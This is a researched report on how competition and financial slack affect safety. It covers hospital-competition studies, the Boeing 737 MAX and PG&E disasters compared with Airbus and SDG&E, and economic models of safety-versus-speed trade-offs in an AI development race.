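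Later studies of patients who can choose their hospital have produced mixed results. In *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, Gaynor, Propper and Seiler found that the reform saved lives among heart bypass patients. But Propper also cites a study that found no effect on deaths in a similar group, and research that found no change in how well patients said they had recovered from hip and knee replacements. An author writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, thought the original studies were as rigorous as possible but were limited by their reliance on routine hospital records.

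Together, the English studies make it likely that competition at fixed prices modestly reduced heart attack deaths, but they don't establish a benefit for every kind of care. They also can't separate the effects of choice, fixed prices, better information and new private clinics, because the government introduced all of these within a few years.

### Management and mergers

Better management is a plausible reason for the fall in deaths. Bloom and colleagues interviewed managers at NHS hospitals and scored their practices. According to Cooper and colleagues, an improvement of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a heart attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower.

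Good management might attract patients and drive rivals away, so Bloom and colleagues used political pressure to keep hospitals open as a source of competition unrelated to quality. Closing a hospital is unpopular, and governments avoid it where they might lose a seat in parliament. Hospitals in closely contested areas therefore have more hospitals nearby, and Bloom and colleagues found that they were also better managed.

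Between 1997 and 2005 the government merged many English hospitals, and the median number in a local market fell from seven to five. Propper reports that the merged hospitals did not have better clinical results, shorter waits or higher productivity, and that their finances got worse. Larger size and fewer rivals did not make these hospitals safer, though the mergers did not cause a clear rise in deaths.

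US mergers had similar results. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu et al., 2020) compared 246 acquired hospitals with 1,986 others. Patients' ratings of their care fell modestly after an acquisition, while death and readmission rates did not change significantly. But many acquisitions join hospitals in different towns, which removes little competition, so the study is better evidence about a change of owner than about a rise in market power.

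### When hospitals have less money

A lack of money can increase patient deaths even if the number of rival hospitals stays the same. *Merchants of Death* (Aghamolla and colleagues, 2024) studied US hospitals whose banks had undergone regulators' stress tests, which can lead a bank to lend less. The affected hospitals used their resources more intensively, but their death and readmission rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were, rose. The hospitals had not caused the tighter credit, and the result is consistent with the effect of financing constraints on injuries in other workplaces.

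The price hospitals are paid for treatment also matters. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Yu-Chu Shen, which found that lower Medicare payments led to more deaths, particularly in competitive markets. A hospital with rivals may have less profit elsewhere to make up for the lower payments. The same number of rivals can therefore help patients when treatment is profitable and harm them when it isn't.

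In Kessler and McClellan's data, areas with more hospital beds per heart attack patient had higher death rates, by about 0.4 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in beds. One possible reason is that staff who see fewer cases get less practice. Empty beds are a very different kind of slack from money that managers can spend on better care.

### Patients who cannot choose

Most hospital patients are both the customers and the people at risk. They also have expert help in choosing a hospital, because a family doctor who refers many patients to the same one can learn from their results, even though each patient may have an operation only once. Cooper and colleagues argue that this gives hospitals a reputation to protect, as in Klein and Leffler's account of quality. Airline passengers have no comparable adviser on crash risk, and people who live beside a railroad or a nuclear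 plant may not be customers.

Heart attack patients are more like those bystanders, because they need the hospital's care but can't choose another hospital. After 2006, they seem to have benefited when hospitals competed for other patients, since better management helps all patients. In the 1990s, competition for contracts seems to have harmed them, because hospitals could spend less on emergency care without losing business.

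In other industries, competition can protect bystanders in the same way if customers care about something that also makes accidents less likely. A railroad that repairs its track to deliver freight on time also reduces the risk of derailment for towns along the line. But a stronger tank car that keeps chemicals from leaking after a derailment doesn't speed up deliveries, so competition for shippers' business gives the railroad little reason to buy it.

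## Safety failures at Boeing and Pacific Gas and Electric

Boeing and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had few or no rivals and could usually raise plenty of money, yet each caused disasters that killed many people. Boeing is one of two companies that make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets, and most homes in northern California depend on PG&E's wires and pipes. Researchers can compare hundreds of hospitals, but they have far fewer companies like these to study.

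The Boeing and PG&E cases show that market power and money do not guarantee safety. We cannot use them to estimate how often protected firms fail, since people study these companies because of their disasters. If fifty firms were in a similar position and two had a catastrophe, the failure rate would be 4 percent. If there were only four such firms, it would be 50 percent, and the two case histories would look the same. Hindsight is also a problem, because congressional investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records after Boeing's crashes, but nobody searches the files of a manufacturer with a clean record for equally alarming emails. It therefore helps to compare each company with one that had a similar market position and a better record.

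### The decision to build the 737 MAX

When Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, Airbus became its only serious rival in large jets. A market split equally between two firms has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 5,000. A new competitor would need many years and billions of dollars to enter the market. But Boeing could still lose customers to Airbus, and nearly lost a very important one in 2011.

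The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how Boeing's plans changed. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to use up to 15 percent less fuel. The next month, James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial airplane unit, told employees that Boeing probably wouldn't put new engines on its competing 737. He preferred to design a new small airplane for the end of the decade.

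That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing dropped the plan for a new airplane and offered a 737 with new engines, the 737 MAX. In July, American ordered 260 jets from Airbus and promised to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them MAXs. By the end of August, Boeing had commitments from five customers for 496 MAXs.

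An industry analyst estimated at the time that a new airplane would cost about $10 billion to develop, compared with $3 billion for new engines on the old one. Boeing could have afforded the extra $7 billion. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, according to research by the economist William Lazonick that the committee cites. Together, these come to more than eight times the extra cost of a new airplane.

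Boeing had some reason to fear another new design. It was losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787, its previous one, and by early 2015 production losses exceeded $26 billion. But time was the more pressing problem in 2011, because American was ready to order immediately and Boeing could not have delivered a new airplane soon enough to match the A320neo, however much it spent.

### MCAS and the two crashes

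The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could lead to a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily.

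On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it until they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

Boeing staff had seen warning signs years earlier. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will react within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether a single failed sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the design.

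Many of Boeing's decisions make sense only as a way to avoid extra pilot training. Airlines save money if their pilots can switch from an older 737 to a MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per jet if that training proved necessary. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

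Boeing also cut costs that had less to do with training. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from testing of the MAX's electronics. The next year managers rejected an engineer's proposal to add a backup speed indicator, which the 787 already had, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

The FAA had authorized some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, so the people who were supposed to represent the regulator depended on Boeing for their jobs. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure". The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts in Boeing's favor.

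### What delay would have cost

The MAX program's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and one of their slogans was "the value of a day". In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory near Seattle, warned the head of the 737 program that pressure to meet the schedule was causing quality problems. When they met, Pierson said the military would stop production in such a situation. By his account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

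The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At Boeing's 2018 rate of about 50 jets a month, a one-month stop would have delayed $600 million to $750 million in profit. Boeing would still have earned most of that profit later. It had more than 3,600 orders by March 2017, and an airline that canceled would have had to wait years for Airbus jets because Airbus's order book was also full.

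Rivalry therefore explains Boeing's rush in 2011 better than it explains the company's later decisions. When American was choosing its jets, Boeing could have lost hundreds of sales by responding slowly. By 2016, taking a few more months to connect MCAS to both sensors would have meant paying compensation and angering customers, but Boeing would probably have lost few orders.

Investors did little to discourage the risk before the second crash. Boeing's share price was $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and $440 nine days before the second one. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost at nearly $19 billion, far more than it had saved by not designing a new airplane.

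### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a three-month-old 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's investigation summary, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel, called a door plug, to repair rivets. They didn't file the required paperwork, so nobody inspected the plug after other workers closed it, and the four bolts that should have held it in place were missing.

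The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its workers. It also criticized the FAA for not making Boeing fix known problems with its records of removed parts. No rival product or launch date forced Boeing to leave out the door plug's bolts. But Boeing had lost money every year since 2019, so the accident is weak evidence of how a firm behaves when it has cash to spare.

An expert panel ordered by Congress after the crashes published its review the following month, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and employees who check airplanes doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press. The panel also found no "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's description of itself, according to Isidore and Wallace's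 *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024). The FAA accepted every recommendation, 44 of which were for Boeing, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

### The courts and the FAA since the crashes

Boeing has not stood trial on the criminal charge over the MAX. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to defer the prosecution, but in 2024 it concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by not running an adequate program to prevent fraud. They signed a new agreement in May 2025 that requires Boeing to pay $1.1 billion and make improvements, and the department dropped the case. The payment is less than 2 percent of what Boeing gave shareholders between 2013 and 2019.

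The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, approved the dismissal in November 2025 but warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public, ArcaMax reported. Victims' families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' rights and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

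Families have done better in civil court. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reported that Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash before a jury trial in August 2026. An Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. If each of the 346 victims' families received that much, Boeing would owe about $10 billion, a sixth of its earlier payouts to shareholders. Boeing could have afforded such claims when it designed the MAX, so limited liability is a poor explanation for its choices.

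Shareholders have had less success holding the company's leaders responsible. An appeals court ruled in July 2026 that investors could not sue as a group over statements Boeing made about safety before the door-plug accident, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). A Delaware court dismissed a separate suit against directors and officers over the problems that led to the accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

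The FAA has had more influence on the factory. After the door-plug accident, it limited MAX production to 38 jets a month. While the limit applied, Boeing gained little by hurrying, because it could not deliver more jets. The agency has since relaxed the limit, allowing 47 a month in May 2026, and Boeing was studying further increases, according to Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*. The company is aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

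Boeing is opening another assembly line, but as of November the line still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver jets (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). In 2026 the FAA certified the largest MAX, the 737-10, with what Boeing (2026) calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system. NTSB head Jennifer Homendy said in June 2025 that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but needed to do more (OPB, 2025).

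### Carelessness or rivalry?

Critics of Boeing often describe a protected company that stopped caring about engineering. They date the change to the 1997 merger, which brought in McDonnell Douglas executives. One of them, Harry Stonecipher, said in 2004 that he had meant to make Boeing run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The merger also removed a competitor, so it could have weakened safety both by changing Boeing's management and by reducing competition. The payouts, the missing bolts and the fear of retaliation all fit the critics' account.

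Before Airbus launched the A320neo, Boeing was willing to take its time over a new airplane. It reversed its plans within months of one customer's call, which suggests that it felt threatened. The countdown clock and the promise of no simulator training were responses to Airbus, and Boeing's large market share did not protect it from the risk of losing to the A320neo.

Competition with Airbus does not fully explain Boeing's decisions. A firm that is short of time but has plenty of money should spend freely on precautions that don't slow it down. Boeing instead reduced testing to save money and rejected equipment partly because of its cost. The best explanation is that competition set the schedule, and Boeing's leaders chose to run a tight budget while paying billions to shareholders. Former employees' accounts support this, but many of them contacted the committee because they were unhappy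 with Boeing, so they are not a representative sample.

### Airbus in the same market

Like Boeing, Airbus had a single rival and sold to the same airlines, but no design fault caused a fatal A320neo crash in the years when the 737 MAX crashed twice. A two-firm market therefore does not inevitably lead a manufacturer to neglect safety.

Airbus also had an easier task. The A320 dates from the 1980s, two decades after the 737, and already had electronic flight controls. It also stands higher off the ground, so fitting larger engines required less drastic changes. Airbus had moved first and Boeing had to catch up, so the two companies were under very different pressure in 2011 even though they shared a market. Nobody can know what Airbus would have done in Boeing's place.

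Ownership may matter too. The French, German and Spanish governments together hold about a quarter of Airbus's shares, and they care about jobs and national industry as well as dividends. This might make Airbus less inclined to return cash to shareholders, but it does not show that Airbus spent the money on safety.

Airbus's record has serious failures as well. In 2009 an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the crew lost control. Pilots had reported similar trouble with those sensors before. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States. Competition for orders had apparently led its staff to break the law too, though not safety laws.

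Airbus responded to a more recent problem much faster than Boeing did in 2018. In October 2025 an A320 flown by JetBlue suddenly lost altitude, and several passengers needed treatment. Within a month Airbus told airlines to fix a flight-control computer on about 6,000 jets before flying them again, even though it was a busy holiday weekend in the United States. Boeing had left the MAX in service for more than four months after the Lion Air crash while it worked on new software. But Airbus had seen the consequences of that delay for Boeing, so Boeing's example may explain its speed as much as better management does.

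### PG&E and the San Bruno explosion

PG&E's market position was far more secure than Boeing's. The company supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California, and very few of them can switch to another company's pipes or wires. The California Public Utilities Commission sets PG&E's rates and the return its shareholders may earn.

The commission set PG&E's rates several years ahead, based on a forecast of the company's costs, instead of using simple cost-plus pricing. If the company spent less than the forecast, it could usually keep the difference until the next review. Suppose the commission allowed $100 million a year for maintenance and PG&E spent $90 million. Customers would still pay $100 million, and the other $10 million would add to profit before tax. PG&E could therefore gain from cutting maintenance even though it had no competitors.

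On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes, and the company took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas. The NTSB traced the explosion to a badly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956 and wrongly recorded as seamless pipe. A test with high-pressure water would probably have exposed the bad weld, but regulators had exempted older pipelines from such testing. PG&E relied on a cheaper inspection method that can detect corrosion but not defective welds.

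The commission then hired Overland Consulting to compare the money PG&E had collected for its gas transmission business with what it had spent. Overland reported at the end of 2011 that between 1997 and 2010, PG&E had spent about $39 million less on operations and maintenance than its rates allowed, and about $93 million less on investment. From 1999 to 2010, the business took in about $430 million more than it needed to earn its authorized return.

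The spending shortfall was about $132 million, less than a third of the extra revenue, so PG&E could have spent every dollar the commission had allowed and still earned more than its authorized return. The audit shows that the gas business was not short of income, but it does not prove that the unspent money would have prevented the explosion, because PG&E might have spent it on other pipelines. The company as a whole was in bankruptcy from 2001 to 2004, after California's electricity crisis, and this may have encouraged its managers to cut spending.

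In 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E and required its shareholders to spend about half of it on pipeline safety. The next year a federal jury convicted the company of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the NTSB's investigation. The judge fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, and put it on probation for five years.

### The Camp Fire

PG&E was still on probation when one of its power lines started the deadliest wildfire in California's history. On November 8, 2018, a worn metal hook broke on a nearly hundred-year-old transmission tower. The live wire it had held up swung against the tower and showered hot metal onto dry brush. The Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. State investigators found that PG&E had not sent anyone to climb and inspect the tower since at least 2001.

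In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, and was fined about $3.5 million. California generally makes a utility pay for property damage from fires that its equipment starts, even if the utility was not careless. PG&E faced possible civil claims of more than $30 billion from the Camp Fire and the fires of the year before, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It later agreed to give fire victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares.

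Even a wealthy monopoly can therefore be judgment proof. PG&E's shareholders lost a great deal in the bankruptcy, but the company kept its customers, its network and its monopoly.

William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation, complained in 2019 that the company had paid out about $4.5 billion in dividends in earlier years while falling behind on trimming trees near its lines. He barred further dividends until PG&E met its tree-clearing obligations. More trimming would have helped prevent fires that start when branches hit wires, though not the Camp Fire, which began with the broken hook.

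### San Diego Gas & Electric

San Diego Gas & Electric, another California monopoly, operates under the same commission and liability law. Its power lines also started three fires in October 2007 that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,300 homes, and the company paid about $2.4 billion to settle claims.

It then hired meteorologists, built a dense system of weather stations, replaced wooden poles with steel ones and began switching off lines in dangerous winds. Its equipment did not start another fire on that scale in the next fifteen years. PG&E had warned customers near Paradise that it might switch off their power on the day of the Camp Fire, but decided that conditions did not justify doing so.

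Precautionary power shutoffs are a good test of whether a firm with a secure market position is willing to halt service for safety. The utility loses little revenue and almost no customers, while people without power bear most of the harm. San Diego Gas & Electric and PG&E could both afford this caution because they lacked rivals, but San Diego Gas & Electric began using shutoffs years earlier and was the only one of the two to use them regularly before 2018.

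Geography explains part of the contrast. San Diego Gas & Electric's (SDG&E's) territory is about 4,100 square miles, compared with PG&E's 70,000, and it has fewer forests. More than half of its local lines run underground. The two companies had also learned from different disasters. After San Bruno, PG&E put much of its money and attention into its gas pipelines, while SDG&E's worst accident had been a wildfire. But PG&E had also had a warning about wildfires in 2015, when a tree touching one of its lines started a fire that killed two people.

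In 2017 the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers for $379 million of the costs of the 2007 fires, because the company had not managed its lines prudently. The decision gave the company's owners another reason for caution, but it came too late to explain the first improvements.

### Where the spare money went

Boeing and PG&E both had spare money for at least part of the time before their disasters, and much of it went to shareholders. Boeing's board could have approved fewer buybacks and given the MAX program a larger budget. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a shareholder suit proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety before the crashes. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

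Extra money would have bought more tests and better equipment, but it could not have removed Boeing's fear of losing orders to Airbus. The FAA was better placed to do that. If it had required two sensors and simulator training, Boeing's managers could not have saved time by leaving them out. But the FAA would have needed its own engineers to find the danger, because Boeing withheld some of the most important facts.

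California's commission had more direct power over PG&E because it set the company's income. It could have checked each year whether PG&E was spending its safety money, instead of ordering an audit after eight people had died. A commission can also make a utility refund unspent safety money, which removes the profit from underspending. This would not help if the spending forecast were too low or if the utility inspected the wrong things. PG&E, for example, did not know what kind of pipe it had under San Bruno.

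Boeing and Pacific Gas and Electric differed most clearly from Airbus and San Diego Gas & Electric, which had better safety records, in how much time pressure they were under, what they had learned from their last disasters, and whether anyone with power over their money or permits checked the particular hazard that later killed people. Payouts to shareholders alone do not distinguish the two pairs, since Airbus and San Diego Gas & Electric also paid dividends. The number of rivals does not either, since Boeing and Airbus each had one and neither California utility had any.

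## Models of how rivals and resources change safety effort in an AI race

Boeing hurried the 737 MAX because it feared losing customers to Airbus. Economists and AI researchers have modeled the race to build advanced AI as a similar problem with more at stake. In their models, each developer divides its effort between speed and safety, the first to succeed gains the most, and a disaster harms everyone, including developers that were careful. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people can. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but they do not measure how real companies behave. They reach different conclusions about whether more rivals make a disaster more likely.

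### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of an AI race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

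Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to the rival, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the rival, while losing is worth 0.1. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.75, and the risk falls to 25 percent. With a lead of 0.8 or more, it can choose full safety and still win.

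The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety because the lead has no other use. Winning by a wide margin brings no greater reward than winning narrowly, and there is no further product to build or sell.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If everyone's capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so the leader has less room for caution when there are more teams. The risk also depends on what teams know about capabilities. The table gives the risk of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2.

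| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to cut corners. They also found that extra teams, which usually add danger, can make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

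Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objected to two extreme assumptions in the model: that the tiniest advantage guarantees victory, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When luck also affects who wins, public information is often safer than private information, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Risk also rises as the losers' systems contribute more to the danger, because losers tend to be weaker teams that put less effort into safety.

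### Dividing resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that each split a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to spend a larger share of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

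They also found that firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, and that with more firms they expect to lose but race anyway. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above.

A simplified model, which does not use the paper's own equations, shows how this can happen. Each of N equal firms has resources R and puts a share s into safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of x = R(1 − s) a year, and its AGI is safe with probability s. The first firm to succeed gains V if its AGI is safe, and every firm loses D if it isn't. With a discount rate of r, a firm's expected payoff is

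U = x[sV − N(1 − s)D] / (r + Nx).

Each firm adds speed until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

sV − (1 − s)D − U = (1 − s)(V + D).

The left side is the benefit of reaching AGI now instead of continuing the race. The right side is what the firm loses because its own AGI becomes less safe.

Suppose V = 2, D = 1 and r is 10 percent, and the industry would reach AGI at a rate of 1.2 a year if it spent everything on speed. If two firms share the industry's resources equally, each spends about 28 percent of its resources on speed, and the risk of disaster when AGI arrives is also about 28 percent. With six firms, both figures rise to about 35 percent, and the expected wait for AGI falls from 3.0 years to 2.4.

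With six firms, each firm expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. It has a one-in-six chance of building AGI first, so its expected gain from the prize is about 0.22, while its expected loss from disaster is 0.35. It would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI. But if someone is going to build it, the firm expects a payoff of 0.95 from being first and −0.35 from letting a rival be first. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race. Common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them to race.

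In the simplified model, the critical number of firms is 2 + V/D, or four in this example. The table shows the risk of disaster when each firm's resources quadruple.

| Number of firms | R = 0.1 | R = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 34.8% | 35.4% |

Extra resources make AGI arrive sooner. In a race between two firms, each expects to gain on average when AGI arrives, so a firm that hasn't won yet still has good prospects and less reason to hurry. With six firms, each expects to lose on average, so an earlier arrival makes it more urgent to finish first.

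The changes in risk are small in this example, and the critical number depends on how firms value the prize and the disaster. If they thought a disaster was ten times as bad as the prize was good, the critical number would be 2.1, and extra resources would raise the risk with as few as three firms. Because the firms are equal, the example doesn't show the effect of a lead.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, a cautious public project, or a binding commitment by one firm to go slower can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Cutting firms' resources could backfire if there are few firms.

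### Two rivals as the worst case

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a different conclusion about extra competitors. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), danger appears once there are two rivals, but further rivals reduce it.

Each player chooses x, how loosely to restrain its technology. A looser technology is stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. If there is no catastrophe, a player wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α, where a higher α means strength has more effect on who wins. Only the loosest technology affects the risk, so a player that is stricter than the others lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends on the player that values winning most.

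If the risk rises in proportion to x, the lowest risk that competition can sustain is

P = 1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

where π is the value of winning to the most eager player, relative to the harm of a catastrophe. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the risk is 42 percent with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. There is always a worse equilibrium too, in which everyone is as reckless as possible because everyone else is.

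The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes a disaster. In a contest like Polborn's, more rivals make recklessness less tempting. A small increase in recklessness raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. The danger to the player does not shrink in the same way, because its less safe technology can kill it whether or not it would have won.

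If only the first AGI matters, a firm's carelessness harms it only when it wins, which happens with probability 1/N. Relative to that expected harm, the gain from recklessness is proportional to (N − 1)/N, or 0.5 with two firms and 0.8 with five, so more rivals make recklessness more tempting. In the table above, the risk rises with the number of firms even when each firm's resources stay the same, so the result doesn't depend on firms dividing a fixed pool.

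The better assumption for AI depends on the kind of disaster. If the first AGI quickly becomes too powerful for later systems to matter, only the winner's safety counts. If several companies' systems could each cause a catastrophe, the losers' safety counts too. Polborn's model also assumes that all systems share the same unknown threshold, so ten equally lax systems are no more dangerous than one. If each system instead brings a separate chance of disaster, more developers add risk even if each becomes a little more careful. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled that case with one to five labs and found that each additional lab raised total risk.

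### Would a leader use its lead for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to get safety right, while a close race with China would leave no room for caution. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". His argument is about countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies, and Armstrong and colleagues' two-team result supports it.

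One objection to seeking a lead is that doing so can reduce safety more than having the lead later improves it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing sacrifices safety and makes opponents more likely to race, and that its proponents may overestimate the benefits of winning. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show what a company should do with a lead it already has.

A company may also use its lead to build more capable models. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra pointed out in 2025 that a lab with better internal models can use them to develop the next ones faster and pull further ahead. Slowing down would give up some of that growing advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that a company building AGI in secret would lose the outside experts who might notice its mistakes. Rivals can provide some of this scrutiny by testing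 each other's products and publishing competing research, so a company far ahead may have fewer people able to check its work.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for both uses of a lead. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge.

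In the pacing equilibrium, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. It uses part of its lead for profit and part for caution. If the risk of disaster is low, neither firm ever slows down. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced, and by 5 percent if they moved only as fast as safety knowledge allowed and avoided all risk. If the yearly risk from racing is constant, the firms do better by racing together only when that risk is below 5 percent. Even when the risk is higher, a firm may race because it expects its rival to.

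Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger hidden lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, but their teams choose a safety level only once. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, those teams cannot use what they learn to reward or punish a rival's behavior.

Gan's model suggests how much a secure position might slow a lab down. It covers AI's advance from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three competing labs complete this advance in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If speed did not affect who won the commercial prize, they would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 percent. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent.

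Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, and chose the strength of competition so that racing labs would move at that speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model is not evidence that competition makes labs move fast. It also leaves out revenue from customers during the race. A real leader would earn money from each better AI model, and a pause would delay those earnings even if no rival could catch up. In US metal mines, a similar opportunity cost led to more injuries when prices rose, although no mine risked losing its customers to a rival.

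A long lead could also make the follower more dangerous, because actors that hate losing may gamble if they are far behind. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a race in which the follower can catch up over time or take a chance on a more capable but less safe version of the technology. Emery and colleagues describe a related 2021 model in which a wider gap raised the risk of disaster when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low.

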